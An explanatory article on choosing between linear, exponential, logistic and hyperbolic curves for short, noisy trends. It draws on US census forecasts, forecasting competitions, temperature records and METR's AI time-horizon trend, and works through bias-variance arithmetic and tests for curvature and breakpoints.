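# Choosing a curve for a short, noisy trend: linear, exponential, S-shaped or singular

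## What does fitting a curve to a short trend involve?

Trend extrapolation means fitting a mathematical curve to past measurements and extending it to predict future values. Demographers, epidemiologists, climate scientists and technology forecasters do this, often with only ten or twenty measurements. With so few, several types of curve usually pass close to every point, and the choice among them can change the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

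In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and his colleague Lowell Reed fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the thirteen US census counts from 1790 to 1910. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) lists the counts beside the curve's values. The typical gap is about half a million people, and the largest, in 1860, is about one million. The curve levels off at 197 million and gives 184.7 million for 2000. A parabola fitted to the same counts by least squares has a typical gap of about one million, but it gives 285 million for 2000. The census that year counted 281.4 million.

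The thirteen counts gave no reason to prefer the parabola. The logistic fits them twice as closely, and it rests on the sensible idea that growth slows as the land fills up. But the parabola wasn't chosen only in hindsight. Around 1900 the physicist James Stevens fitted one to the first ten censuses and got 287.8 million for 2000, according to Pflaumer, in *Forecasting the U.S. Population with the Gompertz Growth Curve*. The astronomer Henry Pritchett had fitted a cubic to the same ten censuses, and it ran too high in the long run, so the parabola's success is not a general argument for polynomials.

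### Curve plus noise

The usual starting point is a model in which each observation is a point on a smooth curve plus an error:

$$y_i = f(t_i;\theta) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the measurement at time $t_i$, $f$ is the curve family (the type of equation, such as linear or logistic), $\theta$ stands for the family's parameters, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise. Noise covers measurement errors and real fluctuations that the forecaster does not want the curve to follow, such as a recession or a mild winter. Its standard deviation, σ, measures its typical size.

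Fitting a curve means choosing its parameters, $\theta$. The most common method is least squares, which Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2024) describe in *GrowthPredict*, a tutorial on epidemic forecasting, as a search for the $\theta$ that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the data and the curve. The difference between an observation and the fitted curve is the residual. Residuals only approximate the noise, because fitting pulls the curve slightly towards the points, but their spread is the forecaster's main evidence about σ.

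The data are used to estimate $\theta$ and σ, but the forecaster chooses $f$, and the usual margins of error are calculated as if that choice were correct. Pflaumer fitted five families of curve to the 23 censuses from 1790 to 2010 and calculated 99% prediction intervals, which should contain the future value 99 times in 100. For 2050, the logistic interval is 347 to 423 million and the exponential interval is 494 to 638 million, so the two do not overlap.

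### The candidate families

Seven families of curves cover most practical cases. In the table, $g$ is the growth rate $(dy/dt)/y$, the increase per unit of time as a share of the current level. The last column lists the quantities to plot against each other to get a straight line for each family.

| Curve family | Equation | Growth rate | Parameters | Straight when plotted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
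| Linear | $y = a + bt$ | $g = b/y$ | 2 | $y$ against $t$ |
| Power law | $y = a(t-t_0)^m$ | $g = m/(t-t_0)$ | 3 (2 if the start $t_0$ is known) | $\ln y$ against $\ln(t-t_0)$ |
| Exponential | $y = ae^{kt}$ | $g = k$ | 2 | $\ln y$ against $t$ |
| Quadratic on a log scale | $\ln y = a + bt + ct^2$ | $g = b + 2ct$ | 3 | $g$ against $t$ |
| Logistic | $y = L/(1+e^{-k(t-t_0)})$ | $g = k(1 - y/L)$ | 3 | $g$ against $y$ |
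| Gompertz | $y = L\exp(-e^{-k(t-t_0)})$ | $g = k\ln(L/y)$ | 3 | $g$ against $\ln y$ |
| Hyperbolic | $y = C/(t^*-t)$ | $g = y/C$ | 2 | $1/y$ against $t$ |

Four of these curves come from a single growth law, $dy/dt = ky^r$, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sorts them by the exponent $r$. Growth is linear when $r = 0$ and exponential when $r = 1$. Values between 0 and 1 give power laws; for example, $r = 1/2$ gives growth with the square of time. Values above 1 give hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date $t^*$. The table shows the simplest hyperbola, with $r = 2$; leaving $r$ free adds a third parameter. Epidemiologists use values from 0 to 1 because cases of a disease such as Ebola, which spreads through close contact, often grow more slowly than exponentially.

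The logistic and the Gompertz are both S-curves, which accelerate, pass an inflection point where they grow fastest, and level off at a ceiling $L$. The inflection point comes at half the ceiling in the logistic and at about 37% of it in the Gompertz. Far below its ceiling, the logistic is nearly exponential, which makes the ceiling hard to estimate from early data. When $y$ is a tenth of $L$, for example, the relative growth rate is still nine tenths of its starting value.

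A quadratic on a log scale can bend up or down. If $c$ is positive, growth is superexponential, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, but the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. If $c$ is negative, the curve eventually peaks and falls, so it is a poor long-range forecast for anything that cannot shrink.

### Telling the families apart

The simplest way to distinguish the families is by how the percentage growth rate changes, either with time or with the level reached. A constant rate means an exponential, a rate that falls in a straight line as the level rises means a logistic, and a rate that rises in proportion to the level means a hyperbola. Because a logistic's percentage growth rate falls from the start, a quantity whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be on a simple logistic. The statistician Udny Yule drew this conclusion in a 1925 address, which Shulman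 (1997) reprints at length in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*.

Growth rates also explain why the two population curves diverged so much. In 1910 they had nearly the same height, 92.0 and 90.8 million, and the same growth rate, 1.7% a year. But the logistic's growth rate falls as the population approaches the ceiling, reaching 0.2% by 2000, when the parabola's is still about 1.0%. The actual rate over the following decade was 0.9%.

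Pierre-François Verhulst, the Belgian mathematician who named the logistic in 1845, wrote that "one could make an infinite number of hypotheses" about how growth slows (Shulman's translation), and he chose the simplest. The curve's ceiling follows from that choice. Elitzur (2022), in *A General Description of Growth Trends*, kept Pearl's three parameters and changed only the growth law, so that the growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. For the US population in 2020, Pearl's logistic gives 191 million and the altered curve gives 317 million, while the count was about 330 million.

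Plotting the growth rate gives only a rough diagnosis on a short series. Each growth rate is calculated from the difference between neighbouring observations, so it includes the noise in both, which can easily hide a slow drift in the rate. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, add that noise of constant size is a bigger problem for this method than noise proportional to the level. The plot is a good way to draw up a shortlist of curves, but with ten points it will rarely settle the choice.

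### The log scale, and what "a straight line" means

On a log scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms turns $y = ae^{kt}$ into $\ln y = \ln a + kt$, a straight line with slope $k$. Only exponential growth has a constant doubling time, which is $\ln 2/k$. A downward bend on this scale means growth is slower than exponential, and an upward bend means it is superexponential.

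When forecasters talk about extrapolating a straight line, they usually mean a line fitted after a transformation such as taking logarithms. A well-known current example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its measure, the time horizon, is how long humans take to complete tasks at which a model succeeds half the time. METR fits a two-parameter line to the logarithm of the time horizon against the model's release date. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the resulting doubling time for 2019–2025 as 196 days, which is growth of about 3.6 times a year.

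Other transformations turn other kinds of curve into straight lines. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) identifies hyperbolic growth by plotting reciprocals, which decline along a straight line and reach zero on the date when the curve becomes infinite. A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Changing the scale can also reveal a poor fit. In *The COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), a logistic curve seems to fit Dutch infection counts well on ordinary axes, but when both axes are logarithmic it fits only near saturation. It fits badly at the beginning, where a power law does much better.

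### Why proportional noise calls for fitting logs

Many growing quantities have noise that grows with them. A count of a thousand might typically be off by a hundred, and a count of ten by one. Both errors are 10%, but least squares on the raw numbers squares the absolute errors, which gives 10,000 and 1, so the fit depends almost entirely on the largest and latest observations.

Pflaumer fitted an exponential to raw census figures by least squares. This method gives an error of 12 million people the same weight in 1790, when it is three times the whole population, as in 2010, when it is 4%. As a result, the best-fitting curve starts at 16.3 million people in 1790, when the census counted 3.9 million.

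The remedy is to write the noise as a multiplier, $y_i = f(t_i)\,e^{\varepsilon_i}$, and take logarithms:

$$\ln y_i = \ln f(t_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

σ is now the same at every level, so each observation gets equal weight. A σ of 0.1 in natural logarithms means that observations typically differ from the curve by about 10%. Because his data span such a wide range, Elitzur minimises squared relative errors, which has nearly the same effect.

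The choice of which errors to minimise can change the shape of the fitted curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models by minimising squared errors in the horizons themselves, and their curve has already passed its inflection point. METR fitted its line by minimising squared errors in the logarithms of the horizons. Ge and colleagues note that the two fits optimise different loss functions, so their errors can't be compared directly.

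Taking logs is not always right. When the noise has constant size, as with a thermometer that is off by the same fraction of a degree in warm years and cold ones, the logarithm exaggerates the errors of the smallest values. It also cannot handle zeros or negative numbers. A reasonable check is whether the residuals widen as the level rises. When a forecast made in logs is converted back to the original units, its exponential is the median of the future value. The mean is slightly higher, by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ if the noise is normal.

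### Interpolation, extrapolation and overfitting

Pearl and Reed's first stated purpose was to estimate the population in the years between ten-yearly censuses, because statisticians needed those figures to calculate death rates. This is interpolation, estimating a value inside the range of the data. The choice of curve family hardly matters for interpolation because observations on both sides constrain the curve. For 1855, the logistic gives 26.6 million and the parabola 27.2 million. Extrapolation estimates values outside the range of the data, where only the equation determines the curve. The gap between the two curves grows from 0.6 million in 1855 to 100 million in 2000.

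More data of the same kind may not help. Elitzur fitted two curves to 231 annual figures for US GDP, from 1790 to 2020, and their errors were 3.95 and 3.98 on his scale. Yet one curve projects a GDP of $42 trillion in 2050, and the other, a logistic, projects $35 trillion. The curves have practically the same shape until growth slows, and American growth has only begun to slow, so only the last twenty years of the series help to tell them apart. The same problem arises with faster growth. In *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011), an exponential and a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date fit the measurements from 1959 to 2009 about equally well.

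A more flexible curve can fit the data more closely, and with enough parameters it can pass through every point. A polynomial with nine coefficients, for example, goes exactly through any nine observations taken at different times. It then reproduces the noise along with the trend, and its forecast extends both. This is overfitting, which improves the fit to the past but worsens the forecast. Even one unnecessary parameter does this to some degree.

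A small artificial example lets us calculate these effects by hand. A forecaster has nine equally spaced observations, at $t = -4, -3, \dots, 4$, and wants to predict the value at $t = 8$. If one step is a year, the observations span eight years and the forecast reaches four years past the last one. The noise is independent between observations and has standard deviation σ, on whichever scale makes σ constant (usually the log scale). The true curve may be a straight line, $a + bt$, or it may bend a little, $a + bt + ct^2$, and the forecaster does not know which. Putting $t = 0$ in the middle simplifies the arithmetic. The times sum to zero and their squares sum to 60, so the least-squares line has height $\bar{y}$, the average observation, at $t = 0$ and slope $\sum t_i y_i / 60$.

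## When does a straight line forecast better than a truer curve?

In the nine-observation example, the fitted line predicts $\bar{y} + 8\hat{b}$ at $t = 8$, where $\hat{b}$ is the estimated slope. Noise disturbs both numbers. The average of nine observations has variance $\sigma^2/9$, and the slope has variance $\sigma^2/60$, because the squared times sum to 60. Since the times themselves sum to zero, the two errors are uncorrelated, and their variances add:

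$$\text{variance of the line} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{9} + \frac{8^2}{60}\right) = 1.18\,\sigma^2$$

The standard error is the square root of this, about 1.09σ.

A quadratic needs an estimate of the curvature $c$ as well. The squared times average 60/9, or 6.67, so the part of $t^2$ that no straight line can imitate is $q = t^2 - 6.67$. It runs from −6.67 in the middle of the data to 9.33 at each end, and its squares sum to 308. Least squares estimates the curvature as $\hat{c} = \sum q_i y_i/308$, which has variance $\sigma^2/308$ and a standard error of 0.057σ. At $t = 8$, $q$ is 57.3, so the quadratic's forecast equals the line's forecast plus $57.3\,\hat{c}$. The error in $\hat{c}$ is uncorrelated with the other two, so again the variances add:

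$$\text{variance of the quadratic} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{9} + \frac{8^2}{60} + \frac{57.3^2}{308}\right) = 11.85\,\sigma^2$$

Its standard error is about 3.44σ, more than three times the line's, and nine tenths of the variance comes from the single extra term. If σ is 0.1 on a log scale, the line is typically off by about 11% and the quadratic by about 41%. (Both figures concern the height of the curve. The new observation will also carry noise of its own, whichever curve the forecaster uses.)

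### The one-standard-error rule

So far the comparison favours the line because it has counted only noise. If the true curve bends, the line is also biased, meaning that it misses in the same direction however the noise falls. At $t = 8$ it misses by $57.3\,c$ on average. The quadratic has no such bias. Expected squared error is variance plus squared bias, which gives:

$$\text{line: } 1.18\,\sigma^2 + 57.3^2\,c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{quadratic: } 1.18\,\sigma^2 + 57.3^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{308}$$

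The shared terms cancel, and the line has the smaller expected squared error whenever $c^2 < \sigma^2/308$, or $|c| < 0.057\,\sigma$. The threshold for $|c|$ equals the standard error of the curvature estimate, and it is the same whether the forecast is one step ahead or twenty.

With σ at 0.1 on a log scale, a series reaches that threshold if its growth rate climbs from 0.20 to 0.29 a year over the eight years of data, which cuts its doubling time from 3.5 years to 2.4. A forecaster could be certain that growth was accelerating and still do no better with a quadratic than with a line, because nine points estimate the acceleration too poorly for the quadratic to help.

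The table gives the typical error at $t = 8$ (the square root of the expected squared error, in units of σ) for different amounts of true curvature. The last column gives the error from fitting both curves and averaging their forecasts.

| True curvature, in standard errors | Line | Quadratic | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 3.44 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 2.55 |
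| 2 | 6.62 | 3.44 | 3.81 |
| 3 | 9.86 | 3.44 | 5.28 |

The line's error grows without limit as the bend gets stronger, while the quadratic's stays at 3.44σ. Averaging the two forecasts uses half of the estimated curvature, which keeps half of the line's bias and a quarter of the variance the quadratic adds. The average is more accurate than either curve when the true curvature is between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors.

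Econometricians call this comparison the mean-squared-error criterion. In 1968, Toro-Vizcarrondo and Wallace turned it into a test of whether a regression estimates better with a restriction on its coefficients (here, $c = 0$) than without one. Wallace (1972), in *Weaker Criteria and Tests for Linear Restrictions in Regression*, objected that the standard F test doesn't capture the tradeoff between bias and variance. The F test checks whether the restriction is exactly true, but a forecaster mostly wants to know whether it is close enough to true to be worth imposing.

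The derivation assumes that the true curve is a quadratic, that the noise is independent and equally large throughout, and that squared error is the right way to score a forecast. Independence often fails in time series, because a recession or a warm spell can push several neighbouring observations the same way. The estimate of $c$ is then usually less precise than σ/√308, so the line remains the better forecast at greater curvature than the simple formula implies. *Weaker MSE criteria and tests for linear restrictions in regression models* (1977) extends the criterion to such errors, but only as an approximation for large samples, not for samples as small as nine points. If the true curve is neither a line nor a quadratic, both forecasts are biased and the formula no longer determines which is better.

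The rule depends on the true curvature, but the forecaster has only an estimate. Suppose the trend is straight, the noise is normal, and the forecaster keeps the curvature term only when its estimate is more than one standard error from zero. That will happen in 32% of samples, those where noise has produced a large false bend, and the typical error at $t = 8$ is 3.1σ, nearly as large as when always using the quadratic. So the decision has to rest partly on knowledge from outside the sample, such as how often similar series have bent.

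### Damped trends

By the same algebra, a flat line at the average forecasts better than the sloped line whenever the true slope is smaller than the standard error of its estimate, σ/√60 or 0.13σ per step. The forecaster can also use only part of the estimated slope.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, built a method on that idea. They started from Holt's exponential smoothing, a standard business method that keeps running estimates of a series' current level $S$ and slope $T$, giving recent observations the most weight. Holt's forecast for $m$ steps ahead is the straight line $S + mT$. Gardner and McKenzie added a damping parameter, φ:

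$$\text{forecast} = S + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^m)\,T$$

When φ is 1 the forecast is Holt's line, and when φ is 0 it is flat. With values in between, the trend fades and the forecast approaches a fixed level. With φ at 0.9, the forecast four steps ahead adds 3.1 slopes instead of four, and it never adds more than nine, however far ahead. Values above 1 make the trend exponential, which Gardner and McKenzie considered "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting.

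Gardner and McKenzie tested damping the trend on 1,001 series that Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues had collected for a 1982 forecasting competition. The series covered company and industry sales, the wider economy and demography. The test compared forecasts with the last six observations of each yearly series, the last eight of each quarterly one and the last eighteen of each monthly one, all of which had been held back. One step ahead, the mean error was 8.3% with damping and 8.7% with Holt's straight line. Six steps ahead it was 17.9% against 19.7%, and eighteen steps ahead 21.7% against 24.8%. The median errors were nearly the same for the first six steps, so at those distances damping helped mainly by preventing a minority of very large misses. Gardner and McKenzie concluded that a linear trend is a reasonable assumption only at short horizons, because it frequently overshoots further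 out.

Yearly data, the usual material for a short trend, behaved differently. In a subset of 111 series that they examined by type, most of the yearly series had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of these yearly series, and average accuracy was about the same with damping as without. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, whose trends were more erratic. But the subset had only 20 yearly series, and a later, larger sample supported the straight line less. *Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2011) fitted the method to the 3,003 series of a later competition. The procedure chose damping for 84% of them, or 70% when the starting values were set from the whole history rather than the first five observations. For the yearly series alone, the paper's figures add up to 71% and 57%.

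Damping every trend can also cause problems. Rudolf Lewandowski's commercial system did this in the 1982 competition. Its median errors were good, but some individual errors were extremely large because its forecasts fell far below series with strong trends.

The lines in these tests were straight on ordinary axes, and they still overshot. A straight line on a log scale climbs faster, so a forecaster needs a better reason than a good fit to extend one for a sales series. The damped-trend studies do not establish this for quantities that have grown steadily by large multiples, because such quantities were rare among the sales and economic statistics they used.

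### Simple and complex methods in competition

The 1982 contest was the first of the M competitions, named after Makridakis. In each, the organisers publish many series, hold back the most recent observations and score forecasts against them. The competitions test forecasting methods in general, so they bear only indirectly on the choice between a line and a curve, but they are the largest body of evidence on whether extra flexibility improves forecasts.

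For twenty years, complex statistical methods mostly did not forecast better than simple ones. *The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) traces this finding to a 1979 study in which a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast had errors 1.4% smaller than those of the Box-Jenkins method, then the leading statistical approach, which models each value from earlier values and earlier errors. In the third competition, M3, which used 3,003 series and reported in 2000, a simple method called Theta still performed best, but it beat Box-Jenkins by only 1%.

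In *Simple versus complex forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2015) found 97 comparisons in 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was more accurate than the complex one or about equal. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complex methods had errors 27% larger on average. For extrapolation alone, simple methods did as well or better in 51 of 62 comparisons. They also cite a 1997 review of population forecasting, which found complex models no more accurate than simple ones in six studies and more accurate in one.

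Green and Armstrong call their assessment crude and note that the studies define simplicity in different ways. They count a method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand how it works, however many variables it has. Their review is therefore weaker evidence for a straight line than it looks, since most users could also understand a parabola. The advantage of simplicity also shrank across the M competitions. Simple methods had errors 34% smaller than complex ones in the first competition, 27% smaller in the second and less than 1% smaller in M3. Green and Armstrong suggest that contestants had learned by then how hard simple methods are to beat, and had entered fewer of the complex methods that had failed badly.

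The M4 competition of 2018, which used 100,000 series, reversed Makridakis and Hibon's conclusion. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network. Its forecast error was 9.4% smaller than that of the main benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. Makridakis and Petropoulos wrote that complex methods had proved well ahead of simple ones. Complexity alone was not enough, however. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. The six entries that used only machine learning all did worse than the benchmark, and five of them did worse than a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast. The success of combinations fits the table above, because averaging removes much of the variance and only part of the benefit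 of flexibility.

*The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) reports on 5,507 teams that forecast 28 days of Walmart's sales, broken down into 42,840 series. The winner, an undergraduate in South Korea, trained 220 machine-learning models and averaged six of them for each series. The resulting error was 22.4% smaller than that of the best benchmark, which used exponential smoothing. Only 415 teams, or 7.5%, beat that benchmark.

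The gains were largest where the data were smoothest. The fifty best teams improved on the benchmark by 40% on average for total sales, but by only 3% for individual products, whose daily sales are erratic and full of zeros. A short, noisy trend is in many ways more like the sales of an individual product than total sales.

### What a large collection of series makes possible

All fifty of those teams trained one model on many series at once, which Makridakis and colleagues call cross-learning. Suppose a hundred series of nine observations each share the same curvature and have independent noise with standard deviation σ. Pooling them cuts the standard error of the curvature by a factor of ten, from 0.057σ to 0.0057σ, so a bend a tenth as strong becomes worth modelling. A forecaster with only one of those series would still do better to leave that bend out of the model.

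*Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) gives a more general argument that does not require the series to resemble each other. Fitting each series separately adds parameters with every new series, so total complexity grows with the size of the collection. One shared method has the same complexity however many series it is applied to, so it can be far more elaborate than each separate fit.

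A collection of series also gives forecasters more past data for testing models. The winner of M5 chose among models by checking them on the last four 28-day windows of data, across thousands of series. A single series of nine points has room for only a few such checks, each with one or two outcomes. Even in M5 the checks misled some teams. 672 teams submitted at least one set of forecasts that would have beaten the benchmark, but only 415 picked such a set as their final entry.

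Pretrained forecasting models now offer some of this benefit to people who have only one series. These models are trained on large collections of series and can forecast a new one from its history without further fitting. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review, describes short series as a natural use, since they leave little data to estimate a model from. It lists three pretrained models that beat every statistical baseline on the GIFT-Eval benchmark. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) finds the same on ten continually updated datasets.

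It is unclear how much of this carries over to ten yearly points. The largest gains in *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) are on seasonal series with a rich structure. On one such dataset, the best pretrained models have errors of about 4% twelve steps ahead, against 14% for a Box-Jenkins model. A short yearly series has no seasons and very little structure beyond its trend. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) also found, in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, that a pretrained model's skill depends heavily on the fields its training data came from. A model trained on sales and electricity demand may have learned how often trends fade in those fields, which is weak evidence about, say, the cost of a new technology.

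Forecasters can borrow from other series without any such model. Someone with nine observations of one technology's cost might check how often and how strongly the trends of forty other technologies bent, then judge whether the curvature in their own series is likely to exceed 0.057σ. The one-standard-error rule needs this kind of outside knowledge, which is reliable only if the comparison technologies are well chosen.

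### When a line is enough, and when it fails

The one-standard-error rule only compares a line with a quadratic, so a line can pass it and still forecast badly. At the threshold both are poor, with typical errors of 3.4σ at $t = 8$. Whether a line is good enough depends mostly on how far ahead the forecast goes. A bend at the threshold is almost invisible in the data, since it raises the ends by about half of σ and lowers the middle by less. Yet the line misses the true curve by 1.0σ one step past the last observation, 3.3σ four steps past and 7.8σ eight steps past. If σ is 0.1 on a log scale, those are errors of 11%, 39% and a factor of 2.2. A line through eight years of data can therefore forecast next year well and eight years ahead badly, with no sign of the difference in the data.

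The curvature also has to be weak on the scale where the forecaster draws the line, so the choice of scale comes first. Taking logs, for example, can straighten a bend without adding a parameter, whereas describing the same bend with a quadratic term adds one. Before considering a more flexible curve, it is therefore worth looking for a scale on which steady growth is plausible and the noise is even.

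A line also assumes that the causes of past growth will keep working at the same strength. A log-scale line that extends the US population's 1910 growth rate of 1.7% a year gives about 420 million people for 2000, about 50% more than the census counted. Birth rates fell and Congress restricted immigration in the 1920s, and the earlier counts reflected neither change. Where the causes are steadier, a line can hold for a long time. Hindcasts, which compare old forecasts with later data, can test whether it does.

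The case against a straight line is clearest when the quantity has a fixed limit. Suppose the share of households that own some device rises from 60% to 80% in four years. A straight line reaches 100% after another four years and 120% after eight, and a straight line on a log scale reaches 100% even sooner. A better scale is the odds, the ratio of owners to non-owners. The odds rose from 1.5 to 4, a factor of 2.67, and if they grow by that factor every four years, the share will be 91% after four more years and 97% after eight. A straight line in the logarithm of the odds is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and it has only two parameters, like any other straight line. But the device may never reach every household, and if the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from the same few points, the curve has a third parameter, whose uncertainty adds to the variance of the forecast.

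## How can you tell whether the curvature is real?

A forecaster who suspects that a trend is bending can plot the residuals from a straight line, add a quadratic term, compare early and late periods, drop the points at the ends, and allow for noise that persists from one observation to the next. These checks miss different things, so it is worth running all of them. But with only nine or ten points, even all five together often miss bends large enough to spoil a forecast.

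### Plotting the residuals

When the true curve bends upward, the residuals from a straight line tend to be positive at both ends and negative in the middle. In the nine-observation example, they follow $c(t^2 - 6.67)$ plus noise. At the break-even curvature of $c = 0.057σ$, this pattern is too small to see in the noise. A curvature of $c = 0.19σ$ puts the ends 1.8σ above the line and the middle 1.3σ below it, and the pattern is usually easy to see.

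The plot can also reveal problems that would distort a curvature test, such as a jump in level, a single wild observation or noise that widens as the level rises. But random noise produces arcs too. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill (2017) argue in *Global temperature evolution* that a noisy record will inevitably contain episodes that look like a change of trend, so a striking plot is only a reason to test for curvature.

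### Adding a quadratic term

The standard test fits $a + bt + ct^2$ and divides the estimate of $c$ by its standard error to get a t-ratio. If the trend is really straight and the noise is independent and normal, the t-ratio exceeds a known threshold in absolute value in only 5% of samples. The threshold is 1.96 in very large samples but 2.45 with nine observations, because the forecaster has to estimate the noise's standard deviation, σ, from so few residuals.

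For $n$ observations spaced one step apart, the standard error of the curvature is

$$\text{SE}(\hat{c}) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{I_n}}, \qquad I_n = \frac{n(n^2-1)(n^2-4)}{180}$$

$I_n$ measures how much information the observations hold about curvature. For nine points it is 308, the figure in the earlier calculation.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a bend that exists. With nine points, the power is 14% when the true curvature is one standard error, 39% at two and 71% at three. It reaches the usual target of 80% at about 3.4 standard errors, or 0.19σ. If σ is 0.1 on a log scale, 80% power would require the growth rate to rise from 0.20 to 0.51 a year over the eight years of data, which would shorten the doubling time from 3.5 years to 1.4.

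When the true curvature is between one and about 2.3 standard errors, the quadratic forecasts better than the line, but the test misses the bend more often than it finds it. An insignificant t-ratio from nine points is therefore weak evidence that the trend is straight. A significant t-ratio can also mislead, because a weak bend usually passes the test only when noise has exaggerated the estimated curvature.

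The test improves quickly with more data, because $I_n$ grows roughly with the fifth power of $n$. It detects the nine-point break-even curvature 46% of the time with twelve points and 80% of the time with fourteen, when $I_n$ is 2,912 and that curvature equals 3.1 standard errors. But the fourteenth observation comes at $t = 9$, so the forecast date of $t = 8$ has passed by the time the test can reliably detect the curvature.

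Measuring more often helps much less than measuring for more years. Seventeen yearly observations have an $I_n$ of 7,752, while seventeen half-yearly observations over the original eight years provide only 485 on the same scale, and less if neighbouring half-years share noise.

### Comparing sub-periods

Many analysts fit one line to the early data and another to the recent data, then compare the slopes. With nine observations, a slope fitted to four points has a standard error of 0.45σ, compared with 0.13σ for all nine. If the trend is quadratic, the slopes of the first four and last four points differ by $10c$, and comparing them is about 90% as sensitive as testing the quadratic term. The comparison is also easy to explain and does not assume that the bend is smooth.

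Comparing the slopes of lines fitted to the earlier and later data goes wrong if the lines don't have to meet and the analyst ignores the jump between them. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, criticises a paper by Jin and Pu that compared global temperatures before and after 2011 in this way. On Hausfather's average of six datasets, the recent line starts 0.11 °C below the end of the earlier one, which gives it a slope of 0.41 °C per decade. When the lines have to meet, its slope is 0.32 °C per decade.

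A Chow test checks whether a regression's coefficients differ before and after a given date, and it counts any jump between the two fitted lines as an extra parameter. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied it to a claimed slowdown in warming after 2001. In the Met Office and University of East Anglia's HadCRUT temperature record, the two slopes looked significantly different on a naive comparison. The Chow test gave a p-value of 0.06, meaning that a steady trend would produce a difference at least that large 6% of the time. When the lines had to meet, none of five datasets showed a change with even 80% confidence.

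### Dropping the end points

The observations at the ends have the most influence on a quadratic. In the nine-point example, the first and last supply 57% of the information about curvature. If noise pushes the last observation 2σ too high, the estimated curvature rises by slightly more than one standard error. Refitting without the last point, and then without the first, shows how much the bend depends on each.

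Refitting without the last observation also removes information. $I_n$ falls from 308 to 168, so the t-ratio of a genuine bend would typically drop from 2.5 to about 1.8 and lose its significance. The estimated curvature typically moves by 0.05σ, nearly a full standard error, even when nothing is wrong with the point. A change of sign or a much larger shift is a better reason for suspicion than a t-ratio that falls below the threshold.

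### Allowing for correlated noise

Noise is autocorrelated when each observation's error resembles the previous one's. In the simplest model, AR(1), each error is a fraction φ of the last one plus a new random shock. Such noise drifts slowly, and over a short stretch the drift can look like a bend. The usual standard error is then too small, because the estimated curvature varies more than the formula assumes. The fitted curve also follows part of the drift, so the residuals understate the noise.

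In the nine-point example with φ at 0.5, these two effects inflate a typical t-ratio by about half, and a nominal 5% test finds a bend in a straight trend roughly 15% of the time. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) give a real example in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*. When they fitted broken lines to the HadCRUT record assuming independent errors, they found changes of trend in 2000 and 2012. These changes disappeared once the model allowed for autocorrelation.

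Autocorrelation is hard to estimate from a short series. With nine points, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about a third and is biased downward. Taking a value from a longer series of the same kind is safer, as is checking whether the bend survives an assumed φ of 0.3 or 0.5.

### A break date chosen from the data

A breakpoint is a date when a trend's slope changes abruptly. If a forecaster names the date in advance, for example because a law took effect that year, an ordinary t-test or Chow test works. More often the forecaster picks the date because the data seem to bend there. The test then compares the largest of many differences with a threshold meant for a single difference.

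Rahmstorf and colleagues measured the effect on the claimed slowdown of 2001–2014. They simulated steady warming with random noise. In the HadCRUT data, a 14-year period chosen in advance would show a trend as low as the observed one less than 2% of the time. But 31% of the simulated records contained at least one such period between 1972 and 2014.

In a similar simulation, Hausfather generated 5,000 records that warmed at a constant 0.20 °C per decade, tried every split year from 1980 to 2015 in each, and kept the split with the largest contrast. Using a test with a nominal error rate of 5%, he found a significant acceleration in 22% to 34% of the records, depending on how the test compared the slopes.

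Searching for the break date calls for a higher significance threshold. The statistician Robert Davies pointed out in 1977 that the break date is a parameter that exists only if there is a break, so the usual t and F distributions do not apply. Triacca and Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, describe the standard solution, the Quandt likelihood ratio or sup-F test. The test calculates a Chow statistic at every candidate date, leaving out perhaps the first and last 15% of the sample, where the estimates are unstable. The break is significant only if the largest statistic exceeds the critical value that Donald Andrews derived for this maximum.

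Andrews's values are for large samples, so a forecaster with a short series needs to run a simulation. The forecaster fits a straight line, generates thousands of artificial series with the same slope and noise, and runs the complete search for a break on each one. Beaulieu and colleagues did this for the 54 yearly temperatures from 1970 to 2023. They found that a change in slope needed a t-ratio of 3.11 after a search, compared with 2.01 if the date had been fixed in advance. The same correction applies to the breaks that analysts report in measures of AI progress.

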